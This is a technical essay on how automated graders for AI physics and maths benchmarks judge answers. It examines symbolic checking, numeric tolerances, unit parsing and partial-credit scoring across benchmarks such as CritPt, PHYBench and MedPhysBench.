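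SymPy couldn't parse the LaTeX in about 9% of the answers ASyMOB graded. For these, the grader uses a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to translate the formula into SymPy code instead of marking the answer wrong. The translator receives only the final formula, without the key or the rest of the response, and isn't used to decide whether the answer is correct. This seems a good compromise. If half of the unparsed answers are correct, a grader like Putnam-AXIOM's would lose 4.5 points of accuracy from parsing failures alone. The translator might still change a wrong formula into a similar, well-known one, such as turning mv² into ½mv² when the answer is a particle's kinetic energy, but this is probably rare because translation is a fairly easy task.

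For indefinite integrals, the grader accepts an answer that differs from the key by a constant, because any constant of integration is correct. It tests this numerically by checking that the difference is the same at all five points. A physics benchmark could use the same rule for potential energy, but only if the problem leaves the zero point open. If the problem defines the potential energy as zero at infinity, an answer with an extra constant is wrong.

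The questions specify which symbols are real and positive, which is fairer to the model than PHYBench's unstated assumption.

### Asking for code

Another way to avoid LaTeX is to ask the model for a program. In *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025), the model gives its formula and a Python function that calculates it. The grader extracts the function, runs it and the expert's function on the same inputs, and compares the outputs. The algebraic form of the answer therefore doesn't matter, and the answer can include special functions or several outputs. The designers considered putting numbers into the problems and asking for numerical answers, but this would have made the problem statements long and the checks less flexible.

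A grader can reject a correct formula because the model made a programming mistake. In Python, for example, x^2 does not mean x squared, and it raises an error when x is an ordinary decimal number. Such false rejections should become rarer as models get better at programming. False acceptances depend on the inputs, which are the benchmark designer's responsibility.

Consider the collision of an electron and a positron that produces two muons, a standard exercise in particle physics. If E is the total energy and m the muon's mass (both in the same units), the probability of the reaction is proportional to

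(1/E²) √(1 − 4m²/E²) (1 + 2m²/E²)

A model that neglects the muon's mass, m, will answer 1/E². At E = 10m, this is only 0.06% too high because the errors from the two missing factors nearly cancel, so a grader that tests only energies of 10m and above would accept it under a 0.1% tolerance. The answer is 10% too high at E = 3m, and more than twice the correct value just above E = 2m, the minimum energy needed to create the muons.

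TPBench therefore uses inputs from different parameter ranges and avoids values at which the arithmetic becomes unstable. These aims can conflict, since the most revealing inputs are often close to a point where a quantity diverges or vanishes. The paper also acknowledges that some problems in theoretical physics remain hard to check this way.

Choosing inputs by hand takes time, and *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) automates it. Each problem includes the outline of a Python function for the model to complete, and language models pick the test cases. A reaction probability that depends on energy gets a sweep of test points, whereas a question such as which symmetry group a theory has may get only one test. Such a question allows no more than one, but a lucky guess then passes. Having a physicist check a sample of the sweeps would also help, because a language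 model that leaves out the muon's mass in its answers may also fail to test near the threshold.

SymPy can also check the working instead of the answer. In *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics* (2025), an AI model goes through candidate solutions to TPBench problems, about eight steps per solution, and writes a SymPy script for 83% of the steps. It judged 88% of the steps to be correct. The paper cautions that the score is not an infallible ground truth. SymPy can confirm that one equation follows from another, but the model chooses the equations, and a script that correctly verifies the wrong equation will still report success.

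### CritPt's grader

CritPt's problems come from physicists' own research, and its grader combines most of the methods above. According to *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, the model answers in two rounds. It first solves the problem in ordinary prose and LaTeX. It then copies its final answer into the benchmark's Python template for that problem, and is told not to reason any further.

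The benchmark's published example concerns errors in a small quantum computer. Its template declares a SymPy symbol p, defines it in a comment as the error rate of a gate, and leaves one line for the model to fill in with a formula. As a result, the model can't rename p, the key and the response use the same symbol with the same assumptions, and the grader doesn't have to parse LaTeX.

According to the paper, asking for the code straight away might distort the intermediate steps by converting formulas to SymPy too early, and a model should be free to reason in any form. The second round adds a chance of copying errors. It also lets the model correct a mistake without saying so, in which case the grader accepts an answer that the solution never reached. The ban on further reasoning is meant to prevent this, but a prompt can't guarantee it.

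The grader runs the completed template in a sealed environment, with a short list of permitted libraries and a limit of 30 seconds, or longer if the problem's author requests it. The next step depends on the type of answer.

For numeric answers, the problem's author sets the tolerance based on how sensitive the quantity is. If the exact value is known, the default is agreement to 12 significant digits, so for a key of π/4 the grader accepts 0.785398163397 and rejects 0.7854. This is strict but not unfair, because the prompt asks models for an exact value or at least 12 digits unless the problem specifies otherwise.

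To check a formula, the grader starts with SymPy's built-in comparison and simplification. If these are insufficient, it uses routines that its designers wrote for that particular expression. The other graders have no such routines. For example, if the answer key contains a hypergeometric function, the designers can program in the identities that a model is likely to have used, so that the grader accepts correct answers that SymPy alone would reject. Writing these routines takes a lot of work, which is easier to justify for 71 problems than for 35,368.

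For a function, experts choose the test inputs to cover physically meaningful ranges and edge cases. The phrase "physically meaningful" sounds uncontroversial, but an answer from CritPt's own example shows how it can go wrong. One part of the example asks for the fidelity of a quantum state, which is 1 if the computer prepares the state perfectly and less if errors creep in. The key is

F = 1 − (16p²/75)/(1 − 8p/5 + 64p²/75)

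Suppose a model keeps only the leading term and answers 1 − 16p²/75.

| Gate error rate p | Difference in F | Difference in 1 − F |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00000003% | 0.16% |
| 0.01 | 0.00003% | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.04% | 15% |

Good quantum computers have gate error rates of 1% or less. If a grader tested F only in that range, even ASyMOB's tight tolerance of 0.002% would accept the wrong answer every time. F is always close to 1 there, so a relative tolerance on F barely detects errors in 1 − F, the quantity that matters in this problem. Comparing 1 − F instead would reveal the mistake, as would testing at an unrealistic error rate of 10%. The template for the full challenge avoids the issue by requiring a symbolic expression, since SymPy can check exactly whether two rational functions are equal.

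CritPt keeps the answers to 70 of its challenges secret and runs the grader on its own server. Checking individual answers could help people find the correct ones by trial and error, so the server accepts only complete sets of 70 answers, allows ten submissions a day, and reports only the overall fraction correct.

### Operators that do not commute

For ordinary numbers ab = ba, and SymPy assumes this of every symbol unless the programmer says otherwise. Quantum mechanics is full of quantities for which it is false. The operator a† adds one quantum of energy to an oscillator and a removes one, and the order matters:

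aa† = a†a + 1

A grader that treats operators as commuting symbols accepts some wrong answers and rejects some correct ones. For example, the square of an oscillator's position is proportional to (a + a†)², which expands to a² + a†² + 2a†a + 1. If the key is (a + a†)² and a model gives the expansion without the 1, the grader accepts it. That error matters because the 1 is the reason the oscillator's position is uncertain even in its lowest energy state. If the key is instead the full expansion, the same grader rejects the correct answer (a + a†)².

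Besides declaring the symbols non-commuting, the grader needs a rule for reordering them. Without one, SymPy keeps aa† and a†a apart but doesn't apply the relation between them, so if two correct answers differ by aa† − a†a − 1, it won't reduce that difference to zero. The usual choice is normal ordering, which moves every a† to the left of every a and adds the extra terms this creates. Each polynomial in these operators has exactly one normal-ordered form, so two answers are equal if and only if their forms match. *CMT-Benchmark* (2025), a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory, grades operator answers this way.

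Electrons and other fermions need a different rule, because swapping two of their operators changes the sign. A grader that applied the oscillator rule would grade fermion expressions incorrectly, so it has to track which kind of particle each symbol refers to.

A grader can also spot-check operator expressions by substituting matrices instead of numbers. This works well for a few spins, whose operators are small matrices. For an oscillator, the exact matrices are infinite, so a computer has to truncate them. With n rows and columns, aa† − a†a has 1 in every diagonal position except the last, where it has −(n − 1). A grader that compared every entry would reject a correct answer because of that last entry. It should ignore the last few rows and columns, and more of them if the answer contains higher powers.

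Most problem writers avoid the issue of operator order by asking for an answer whose terms commute. The quantum computing example in CritPt involves a circuit of non-commuting gates, but its answer is a fidelity, which is an ordinary function of p.

### Writing problems that a program can grade

A grader's error rate depends heavily on the questions. Question writers for PHYBench must define every variable and avoid requiring outside knowledge or unstated assumptions. Reviewers then check how several AI models respond, because misreadings often reveal ambiguities. They revise the wording until the models interpret it as intended. Finally, 81 physics students tried the 757 remaining problems, of which 500 were kept.

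CritPt specifies symbols, conventions and units in the question, and most of its problems go through at least three rounds of revision. A full challenge takes more than 40 hours of expert work on average. One spin problem with two possible conventions still passed review, which suggests that people have trouble noticing a convention they use every day.

Putnam-AXIOM rewords 221 of its 522 problems because their original answers don't fit in a single boxed expression. One problem asks which positive integers n have a certain property, and the answer is 1 and every n that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4. The reworded version asks for the sum of the first k such numbers, which is 2k² − 4k + 3. A model still has to find the numbers, but the grader only has to check a simple polynomial.

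This works less well if the extra step discards information. Another problem asks for five different integers that, as the roots of a polynomial, leave it with as few nonzero coefficients as possible. The minimum is three, which −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 achieve. The reworded version asks for the number of nonzero coefficients plus the sum of the five integers, which is 3 + 0 = 3. But −3, −2, 0, 1, 4 also sum to zero, and they give four nonzero coefficients. A model that correctly gave three as the minimum but chose these integers would also answer 3, and the grader would accept it even though the integers are wrong.

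It would also accept a guess, and 3 is a reasonable one. Gulati and colleagues found that almost all models scored higher when an evaluation included questions with only two possible answers, such as whether a series converges or who wins a game. They left such questions out of most of their evaluations.

A model can guess some physics answers by pattern-matching, because results such as 0, ½ and π recur in unrelated systems. CritPt therefore asks for quantities that depend on the details of the problem, such as a decimal to several places, a large integer or a formula that changes with the number of dimensions. When a yes-or-no question is unavoidable, it asks several related ones and gives credit only if every answer is right. A model guessing at random would pass a set of three one time in eight and a set of five about 3% of the time, though a model could do better if the answers are related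 in an obvious way.

These restrictions exclude some physics. PHYBench cannot include problems that ask for the energy levels of a particle in a well of finite depth, because those levels have no closed-form formula. CritPt can, because its answers may be numbers or functions. But CritPt favors complicated answers, which tends to rule out some of the most important results in physics, whose importance lies in being simple and universal. For example, the conductance of a two-dimensional electron gas in a strong magnetic field comes in whole-number multiples of e²/h, whatever the material. Explaining why earned a Nobel Prize, but a small integer is too easy to guess to be a good benchmark answer.

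ASyMOB used computer algebra to validate its 100 original problems, and SymPy solves all of them, so any problem the software couldn't solve had little chance of being included. None of these graders can mark an explanation, a sketch of a field or a plan for an experiment. CritPt includes experimental physics, but its grader can only check answers given as a number, a formula or a function.

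## How released graders check numbers and units

A grader can check a numerical answer without algebra, by testing whether the number in the response is close enough to the one in the key. Correct solutions rarely agree to the last digit, because solvers round intermediate results, use slightly different constants and stop at two or three significant figures. The designer therefore has to choose a tolerance, which determines which mistakes the grader can catch. The designer also needs separate rules for units.

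### Absolute, relative and mixed tolerances

Let k be the key and a the number in the response. With an absolute tolerance, the grader accepts the response if

|a − k| ≤ ε

where ε is a fixed amount, such as 0.1 N. According to Wolfram's *"Number" (Comparison Method)*, this is the default in Mathematica's tools for marking quizzes. There ε starts at 0, which allows only for differences at the limit of machine precision, so a question's author will usually want a larger value.

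An absolute tolerance can work for a single question, but not for a whole benchmark, because physical quantities vary so much in size. With a tolerance of ε = 0.01, a grader would accept 0 for a wavelength of 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ m but reject 2.998 × 10⁸ m/s for the speed of light, which is 299,792,458 m/s.

A relative tolerance scales with the key:

|a − k| ≤ τ|k|

With τ = 0.05, the grader accepts anything from 16.91 to 18.69 N for a key of 17.8 N. The result would be the same if both the answer and the key were in millinewtons, because changing the unit multiplies the error and the allowed error by the same factor.

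A relative tolerance fails when the correct answer is zero, which is common in physics because forces balance and fields cancel. The allowed error is then zero too, so only an answer of exactly 0 passes. A model that adds up the forces numerically might get 10⁻¹⁵ N and lose the point. If the grader calculates a percentage error instead, it has to divide by zero.

A mixed tolerance avoids this by adding the two allowances:

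|a − k| ≤ ε + τ|k|

*PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule for a benchmark in which models run experiments in a physics simulator. It sets τ to 5% and adds a small ε in the units of the requested quantity, so that the tolerance isn't zero when the correct answer is a net force of 0 N.

The Python library NumPy uses the same formula in its `isclose` function. Python's own `math.isclose`, which Chan and colleagues cite for the convention, uses the larger of the two allowances instead of their sum. That difference rarely matters, but the default settings do. NumPy's default ε is 10⁻⁸, which is larger than many quantities in atomic physics, so the electron's charge in coulombs (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹) counts as equal to zero. The default ε in `math.isclose` is 0, so a key of zero again matches only an answer of exactly zero.

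AtmosCoder-Bench, the benchmark in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, uses a relative tolerance of 5% for most keys, but accepts any number between −0.05 and 0.05 if the key is zero. Whether an answer passes as zero therefore depends on the unit. A displacement of 4 cm passes if the grader works in metres but fails if it works in centimetres. For electric charge, a tolerance of 0.05 coulombs is so large that almost any wrong answer to a laboratory problem would pass.

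When the correct answer is zero, a sensible tolerance depends on the size of the quantities that cancel. If two 50 N forces balance, a tolerance of 0.05 N is 0.1% of either force and seems reasonable. But the grader can't work out that tolerance from an answer key of 0 N, so the designer has to store one with each zero answer.

### Published settings

*UGPhysics* (2025), a benchmark of 5,520 undergraduate problems, allows an error of 1%. Nusrat uses 0.5%, 1% or 2% in MedPhysBench, depending on the type of calculation. CritPt's experts set the tolerance for each problem. *OlympiadBench* starts from a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ and widens it for physics.

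| Grader | Tolerance | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| AtmosCoder-Bench | 5% | Scores barely change at 10% or 20% |
| PhysMent | 5% plus a small absolute amount | Rounding errors that build up over many simulator calls |
| MedPhysBench | 0.5–2% | Calculated effect of rounding the inputs and the answer |
| UGPhysics | 1%, applied to part of the number | Rounding and differences in unit |

Computer rounding errors, the reason given for PhysMent's 5% tolerance, are far too small to fully explain it. The simulator's 0.005 s time step is a more likely source of error. A model that times a half-second fall can easily be off by one step, which is an error of 1% in the time and 2% in any height the model calculates from it.

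### A wrong answer within 5%

Suppose a problem asks for the period of a pendulum 1 m long that swings out to 30° from the vertical. The familiar formula, T₀ = 2π√(l/g), gives 2.006 s. It assumes that the swing is small. The full period is

T = T₀(1 + θ²/16 + 11θ⁴/3072 + …)

where θ is the largest angle in radians, and this comes to 2.041 s. The familiar formula is therefore 1.7% too low. With a 1% tolerance a grader rejects it, and with 5% the grader accepts it. If the point of the problem was to see whether a model notices that 30° is not a small angle, the second grader gives credit to models that didn't notice.

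| Largest angle | Error of the small-angle formula | Verdict at 1% | Verdict at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.19% | Accept | Accept |
| 20° | 0.76% | Accept | Accept |
| 30° | 1.7% | Reject | Accept |
| 45° | 3.8% | Reject | Accept |
| 60° | 6.8% | Reject | Reject |

This problem doesn't need a wide tolerance. Using 9.8 instead of 9.81 for g changes the period by only 0.05%, so a tolerance of 0.5% would still accept every reasonable value of g.

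AtmosCoder-Bench includes a separate set of 67 "trap" problems, each altered so that the standard method no longer applies, and checks that the standard method's answer differs from the key by much more than the tolerance. The gaps range from 13% to 880%. The traps therefore test whether models notice when an approximation fails badly, but not whether they notice milder failures, such as the one in the 30° pendulum problem.

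### A correct method outside 5%

Some formulas magnify small differences in their inputs so much that a correct method can give an answer that differs from the key by more than 5%. The Boltzmann factor exp(−E/kT), where E is an energy, T the temperature and k Boltzmann's constant, appears in formulas for chemical reaction rates and for the number of charge carriers in a semiconductor. If E/kT is 40, the factor is 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸. If E is 1% larger, the exponent becomes −40.4 and the factor falls by about 33%, to 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁸.

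Ordinary rounding of a constant can make a grader reject an answer reached by the right method. A solver who uses 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ eV/K for k instead of 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ gets a result about 8% too low. A grader with a 5% tolerance rejects it, even though the constant is correct to two figures.

In general, if an input x changes by a small percentage, the result f changes by about S times that percentage, where

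S = (x/f)(df/dx)

For a pendulum's period, S with respect to length is ½, so a 1% error in the length causes a 0.5% error in the period. For the Boltzmann factor, S with respect to energy is −40, so the energy must be accurate to about 0.12% to keep the result within 5%. A designer could ask for the logarithm of the factor instead, or state k to enough digits in the problem.

Logarithmic units have the reverse problem. Sound levels of 87 and 90 decibels differ by about 3%, so they match at a 5% tolerance, but the second sound is twice as intense.

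### Calculating a tolerance

Nusrat estimated these sensitivities by experiment. MedPhysBench generates its problems from templates with random numbers, which made it possible to do the following for each template and difficulty level:

1. Generate 300 problems.
2. Multiply every decimal input in each problem by a random factor between 0.9995 and 1.0005, and solve the problem again. Repeat this 20 times and record the largest change in the answer.
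3. Take the 99th percentile of those changes over the 300 problems.
4. Add the error from rounding the final answer.
5. Choose the smallest of 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5% that covers the total.

One template asks how long a radiotherapy machine should run to deliver a prescribed dose. The machine counts in "monitor units" rather than seconds. Rounding the inputs changed the answer by 0.31% and rounding the answer added 0.50%, so the tolerance is 1%.

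Radioactive decay problems needed a tolerance of 2%. Some of them ask how long a sample takes to fall from activity A₀ to A, which is ln(A₀/A)/λ, where λ is the decay constant. If the activity has dropped by only about 5%, a 0.05% change in A changes the time by about 1%.

The procedure relies on solvers keeping enough digits in their intermediate results. One template requires several distances. Nusrat found that rounding them could change the dose by 1.0%, and raised the template's tolerance from 1% to 2%.

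This seems much better than picking a round number for a whole benchmark, but it accounts only for rounding. A solver who used a slightly different constant or convention could still fail. For example, the American protocol for calibrating radiotherapy beams corrects readings to 22 °C, while the international one uses 20 °C. The two differ by 2 K in about 295 K, or 0.7%. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, once used 20 °C in a problem that named the American protocol, and its answer fell outside the 0.5% tolerance. It would probably have passed with a 1% tolerance.

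### Mistakes below the tolerance

Nusrat also tested which mistakes would still give answers within the tolerances. He listed 97 mistakes that a physicist could plausibly make, such as leaving out a correction or using 1/r instead of 1/r², and calculated the wrong answers they would produce. Many apply at more than one difficulty level, so he tested 180 combinations of mistake and level, each on 500 sets of numbers.

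In 146 of the 180 cases, the typical error was at least twice the tolerance, and the grader rejected 71% to 100% of the wrong answers. In another 26 cases, the typical error was smaller than the tolerance, and the grader rejected at most 48% of them.

Two omissions in answers to the beam calibration problems always passed. One is the polarity correction, which accounts for the slight change in a radiation detector's reading when its voltage is reversed. In one published example, the readings are 15.202 and 15.270 nanocoulombs, and the correction is 0.22%. Leaving it out breaks the protocol, but a grader that checks only the final number with a 0.5% tolerance would still accept the answer.

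Two larger mistakes can also cancel and leave the result within the tolerance, as Nusrat found in answers from GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model.

These figures count each mistake once, however often models make it, so they don't measure the false acceptance rate FA. If models rarely forget the polarity correction, the grader's failure to catch that mistake adds little to FA.

A tolerance also has to be narrow compared with the spread of the correct answers. The hardest calibration problems require the dose per monitor unit, which varies so little between problems that one fixed answer passes 29% of them, even with a tolerance of 0.5%. A score of 35% on these problems would therefore be little better than giving the same answer every time. In every other type of problem, the best fixed answer passes at most 8%.

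### How much the tolerance changes scores

The AtmosCoder-Bench paper measured the effect of a wider tolerance on another benchmark, AtmosSci-Bench. Six models calculated the answers in Python without seeing the multiple-choice options, and the paper graded the same 670 answers per model at tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%.

| Model | Accepted at 5% | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 60.0% | 61.0% | 61.9% |
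| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0% | 54.6% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.6% | 50.6% | 53.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43.3% | 44.0% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.2% | 28.1% | 29.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 19.3% | 20.0% | 21.9% |

Quadrupling the tolerance raised scores by only 1.9 to 3.4 points and left the ranking unchanged. The paper describes 5% as a plateau and concludes that the rejected answers are real errors, not near misses.

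The test supports that conclusion well for answers that are off by more than 5%, but it only tried tolerances looser than 5%. A model that used the small-angle formula for a 30° pendulum would pass at 5%, 10% and 20%, so a plateau above 5% doesn't show that the answers within 5% are right. Grading the same answers at 1% and 2%, and then reading the ones that changed from right to wrong, would show how many approximations and small omissions the 5% tolerance accepts, and how many correct answers need it to pass.

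The plateau may not hold on other benchmarks either. The 670 problems come from 67 templates with ten sets of numbers each, so GPT-5.5's gain of 3.4 points, or 23 answers, could come from as few as three templates. A benchmark with more exponentials might be much more sensitive.

Chan and colleagues found that a 5% tolerance led to some false rejections. In 35 attempts, spread over 10 of PhysMent's 105 scenes, a model had the correct formula but rounded its answer too far, and they changed the verdict to a pass. These were about 1% of the 2,940 attempts, which came from seven models trying each scene under four step limits.

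Rounding can cause an error of more than 5%. For example, rounding 0.14 to 0.1 changes it by 29%. Widening the tolerance to 30% would be a poor remedy. Chan and colleagues relied on the formula, which a check of the final number doesn't include. Some physicists would also say that an answer with one significant figure should be marked wrong if the problem gives three.

### The UGPhysics rule

*UGPhysics* describes an unusual method in which the grader converts the key and the answer to scientific notation and compares only their leading factors, with a tolerance of 1%. For a key of 0.055 s and an answer of 55 ms, the numbers are 5.5 × 10⁻² and 5.5 × 10¹. The leading factors match, so the grader accepts the answer without processing the units.

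As printed, the rule ignores the power of ten, so it would also accept 55 microseconds, or 3.0 × 10⁵ m/s for the speed of light, which is 3.0 × 10⁸ m/s. It also only helps with units that differ by a power of ten. For example, 10 m/s equals 36 km/h, but the leading factors, 1.0 and 3.6, don't match.

The rule can also fail near a power of ten. The numbers 999 and 1,000 differ by 0.1%, but in scientific notation they are 9.99 × 10² and 1.00 × 10³. One leading factor is almost ten times the other, so the grader would reject a correct answer. This should be rare. If the keys are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, fewer than 1% of them are close enough to a power of ten for a 1% rounding difference to cross it.

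The two flaws also have different consequences, because the grader sends only its rejections to a language model for a second opinion. That review may reverse the rejection of 999, but a wrong acceptance stands. The code may include safeguards that the short description leaves out.

If the code works as described, the false acceptances could matter, because power-of-ten errors are common. The four best models in Nusrat's tests made five real errors between them in 2,100 calculations. Three of those were doses off by a factor of ten, which a grader that compared leading factors would have accepted.

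UGPhysics removes all physical constants from formulas before comparing them. This helps when a model writes an angular momentum as ħ and the answer key gives 1, in units where ħ is 1. But if the speed of light c is among the constants removed, the grader treats mc² and mc³ as the same answer, although only mc² is an energy.

Some mathematics graders contain another shortcut that causes trouble in physics. In a script posted on Hugging Face by hjkim00, an option called `include_percentage` makes the grader accept the key multiplied or divided by 100 as well as the key itself, so that 50 matches 0.5 when the answer is 50%. A similar function in AReaL, a training library from inclusionAI, has the option on by default.

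In physics, a factor of 100 can also come from a unit error, such as confusing centimetres with metres. One mistake on Nusrat's list is reading a calibration factor in centigrays as if it were in grays, which makes the dose 100 times too large. A grader with this option would accept that dose.

### Reading the number and its unit

Converting units properly takes more work than either shortcut, most of it before the conversion. Nusrat's grader first joins groups of digits, so that 17{,}273 (LaTeX for 17,273) becomes a single number. It also converts exponents and removes a stated uncertainty such as ± 0.2. It rejects a range or a list of alternatives, so a model can't get credit by giving several possible answers.

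Cleaning a number can remove information needed for grading if the problem asks for a certain number of significant figures. A computer treats 17.8 and 17.80 as equal, but 17.80 indicates more precision. The homework system STACK has tests for significant figures. According to its documentation, these tests must use the answer exactly as the student typed it, because the algebra system behind STACK adds or removes trailing zeros.

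The grader then has to recognise the unit. Nusrat's grader maps different spellings, such as "monitor units" and "MU", to one name. It also drops labels that don't affect the size of the unit, such as "Al" in "2.956 mm Al", a thickness of aluminium. An earlier version graded that answer incorrectly and also failed on "Gy/100 MU", a valid unit that contains a number. One gray per 100 monitor units equals one centigray per monitor unit.

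Ignoring capital letters can also make different units look the same. The script posted by hjkim00 first converts the response and the key to lower case and accepts the response if the two are identical. If the units were still attached at that point, 5 mW (milliwatts) would match 5 MW (megawatts), which is a billion times larger.

AtmosCoder-Bench has the model write a Python function that returns each number and its unit separately, so the grader doesn't have to find the unit in a paragraph of prose. The model still has to name the unit in a form the grader can parse.

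If a response has no unit, the grader could reject it or assume that the model used the unit in the key. Rejection makes sense if the question asks for a unit, as Nusrat's prompts do. AtmosCoder-Bench converts units only when both the response and the key have them, and otherwise compares the bare numbers. This is fairly safe if the problem specifies the unit, for example "Express your answer in µg/m³". If it doesn't, a model that correctly calculates 17,800 mN but writes only "17,800" fails against a key of 17.8 N.

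### Conversion and offset scales

Compound units need one conversion factor for each part. In Nusrat's problems on radioactive drugs, for example, the total activity comes out in megabecquerel-hours but the dose table uses megabecquerel-seconds, so multiplying them without converting gives an answer that is wrong by a factor of 3,600. The grader converts units with Pint, a Python library, while AtmosCoder-Bench has its own table of conversion factors.

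Temperature scales also have different zeros. To convert a temperature from Celsius to kelvin, the grader has to add 273.15, so 25 °C becomes 298.15 K. But a temperature difference of 10 °C is a difference of 10 K, and adding 273.15 would turn it into 283.15 K. The right conversion depends on whether the problem asks for a temperature or a change in temperature, which the grader can't determine from the unit alone.

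The choice of temperature scale also changes how much error a relative tolerance allows. Suppose the key is 25 °C and a model answers 30 °C. A grader with a 5% tolerance rejects the answer in Celsius, where it is 20% too high, but accepts it in kelvin, where 298.15 and 303.15 differ by only 1.7%. At room temperature, a 5% tolerance in kelvin allows an error of almost 15 degrees, which is far too generous for a benchmark on the atmosphere. An absolute tolerance, such as half a degree, would avoid the problem and would also work for a key of 0 °C.

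A correct answer key can also look wrong because it uses a different unit. AtmosCoder-Bench checked AtmosSci-Bench's answer keys and initially flagged 21 of the 67 templates as faulty. A further check that accounted for differences in unit cleared two of them.

### Equal dimensions, different quantities

A grader can reject many wrong units by checking their dimensions, the combination of mass, length, time and so on that a unit represents. For example, newtons can't be converted to metres. But this check can't distinguish between different quantities that have the same dimensions.

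The main example in MedPhysBench is the gray and the sievert. A dose in sieverts is the dose in grays multiplied by a factor for how harmful the radiation is, so 1 Gy is 1 Sv for X-rays and 20 Sv for alpha particles. Nusrat's grader treats the two units as different, so it rejects an answer in millisieverts if the key is in milligrays.

This rule is strict for X-rays, where the dose can be the same number in grays and sieverts. MedPhysBench's shielding problems even include an instruction to take 1 Sv as 1 Gy. If a problem asked for an X-ray dose in milligrays and a model gave the right number in millisieverts, a lenient examiner might accept the answer. Rejecting it still seems right in a benchmark for medical physicists, who have to distinguish the two quantities.

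Graders can confuse other pairs of quantities too. Torque and energy can both be expressed in newton metres, but a torque of 5 N·m is not an energy of 5 J. A frequency of 50 Hz corresponds to an angular frequency of 314 radians per second, but software that treats the radian as the number 1 would convert 50 Hz to 50 radians per second. A designer can handle these cases by storing the type of quantity with the answer key or by specifying the unit in the question.

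Nusrat tested the unit rules on generated answers. The grader accepted all 7,334 correct answers rewritten in an equivalent unit and rejected all 8,234 answers in an incompatible unit. Those tests covered only formats he had thought of. A trial run with four real models revealed three more faults in how the grader read answers, and he fixed them before the main test.

In the main test, the four best models gave 2,100 numerical answers, and the grader rejected nine. Nusrat read all nine and found no case where the grader had misread a number or a unit. Five were real errors, and the other four followed a published shielding report on points that the problems misstated or left open. Even if all four count as false rejections, the false rejection rate FR for these models is about 0.2%. It could be higher for weaker models, which may be less careful about the format. Reading the rejected answers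 can't reveal false acceptances, which would be among the 2,091 that passed.

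## Partial credit from expression edit distance

An examiner would usually give some credit to a student who got a long physics problem right except for one coefficient, but a grader that only accepts or rejects answers gives none. Qiu and colleagues therefore score each PHYBench answer twice, once as right or wrong and once with partial credit. In their example of an electromagnetism problem, one model gets a single coefficient wrong, while another multiplies the wrong quantities together. The first model probably understood more of the physics.

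The Expression Edit Distance (EED) score gives partial credit based on how many changes it takes to turn the answer key's formula into the model's. It uses only the final formula, so correct working earns nothing if the final expression is very different from the key.

### How the score works

SymPy stores a formula as a tree. The tree for 2L sin ωt has seven nodes. The top node is a multiplication, which branches into 2, L and the sine. The sine leads to a second multiplication, which branches into ω and t.

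An edit inserts a node, deletes one or replaces one with another. The edit distance is the lowest total cost of edits that turn the key's tree into the response's tree, and most edits cost 1. To find it, the grader uses an algorithm that Zhang and Shasha published in 1989, which works out the distances between small branches first and reuses them for larger ones. The grader then divides by the size of the key:

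r = edit distance / number of nodes in the key's tree

A response that matches the key scores 100. If r is between 0 and 0.6, the score is 60 − 100r, and if r is above 0.6, the score is 0.

Suppose the key is 2L sin ωt and a model answers 2L sin 2ωt. One insertion, a 2 next to ω and t, turns the key into the model's answer. So r is 1/7 and the score is 60 − 14.3, or about 46.

The same slip costs less in a longer formula:

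| Key | Nodes | Score if the model writes 2ωt instead of ωt |
|---|---|---|
| sin ωt | 4 | 35 |
| 2L sin ωt | 7 | 46 |
| x₀ + v₀t + 2L sin ωt | 12 | 52 |
| x₀ + v₀t + ½at² + 2L sin ωt | 18 | 54 |

The model doubles the frequency in every row, and the extra terms don't make that mistake less serious. A benchmark with long answer keys will therefore give more partial credit than one with short keys, even if the models make the same mistakes. A wrong answer always scores less than 60, however long the key is.

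Physics formulas are often sums of terms with separate causes, and a model may forget one of them. Qiu and colleagues give this formula for an electric potential:

V = −E₀r cos θ + Q/(4πε₀r) + p cos θ/(8πεr²)

The three terms come from an external field, a charge and a dipole (a pair of opposite charges a short distance apart). Leaving out the dipole is one mistake, but the grader has to delete all 14 nodes of that term. EED therefore has a discount for inserting or deleting a whole branch. For a branch with x nodes,

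cost = min(x, 0.6(x − 5) + 5)

The first five nodes cost 1 each to delete and the rest cost 0.6 each, so deleting the 14-node dipole term costs 10.4 instead of 14. The full formula has 33 nodes, so the discount raises the score from 18 to 28.

A blank answer still scores 0 despite the discount, because deleting an entire tree of x nodes, where x is more than five, adds 0.6x + 2 to the edit distance, which makes r greater than 0.6.

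### The claimed gain in efficiency

Qiu and colleagues claim that 500 problems scored with EED are as informative as about 1,500 scored as right or wrong. If that were true, partial credit would save a lot of work, since 178 students helped write and check PHYBench.

The evidence is a bootstrap test, which draws new samples at random from the existing results, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the average score varies between samples. Qiu and colleagues drew 1,000 samples for each of 19 models. They divided the standard deviation of each score by its mean to get a relative uncertainty. This shrinks with the square root of the number of problems, so they defined

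efficiency = (relative uncertainty of accuracy / relative uncertainty of EED)²

Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, had an accuracy of 36.65% with a standard deviation of 1.97, and an EED score of 49.40 with a standard deviation of 1.71. The relative uncertainties are 5.4% and 3.5%, so the efficiency is about 2.4. The average efficiency across the 19 models was 3.04.

This measure is flawed because a higher mean alone can raise it. Adding 20 points to every model's accuracy would provide no information about any model, but it would raise Gemini's score to 56.65 with the same standard deviation of 1.97. The formula would then give an efficiency of 2.4, the same as for EED.

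Qiu and colleagues noticed a version of this problem. When they raised the maximum score for wrong answers from 60 to 70, average efficiency relative to plain accuracy rose from 289% to 424%, which they call an artifact of moving imperfect scores closer to full marks. I would apply the same objection to the maximum of 60, because raising it from 0 also moves imperfect scores closer to full marks.

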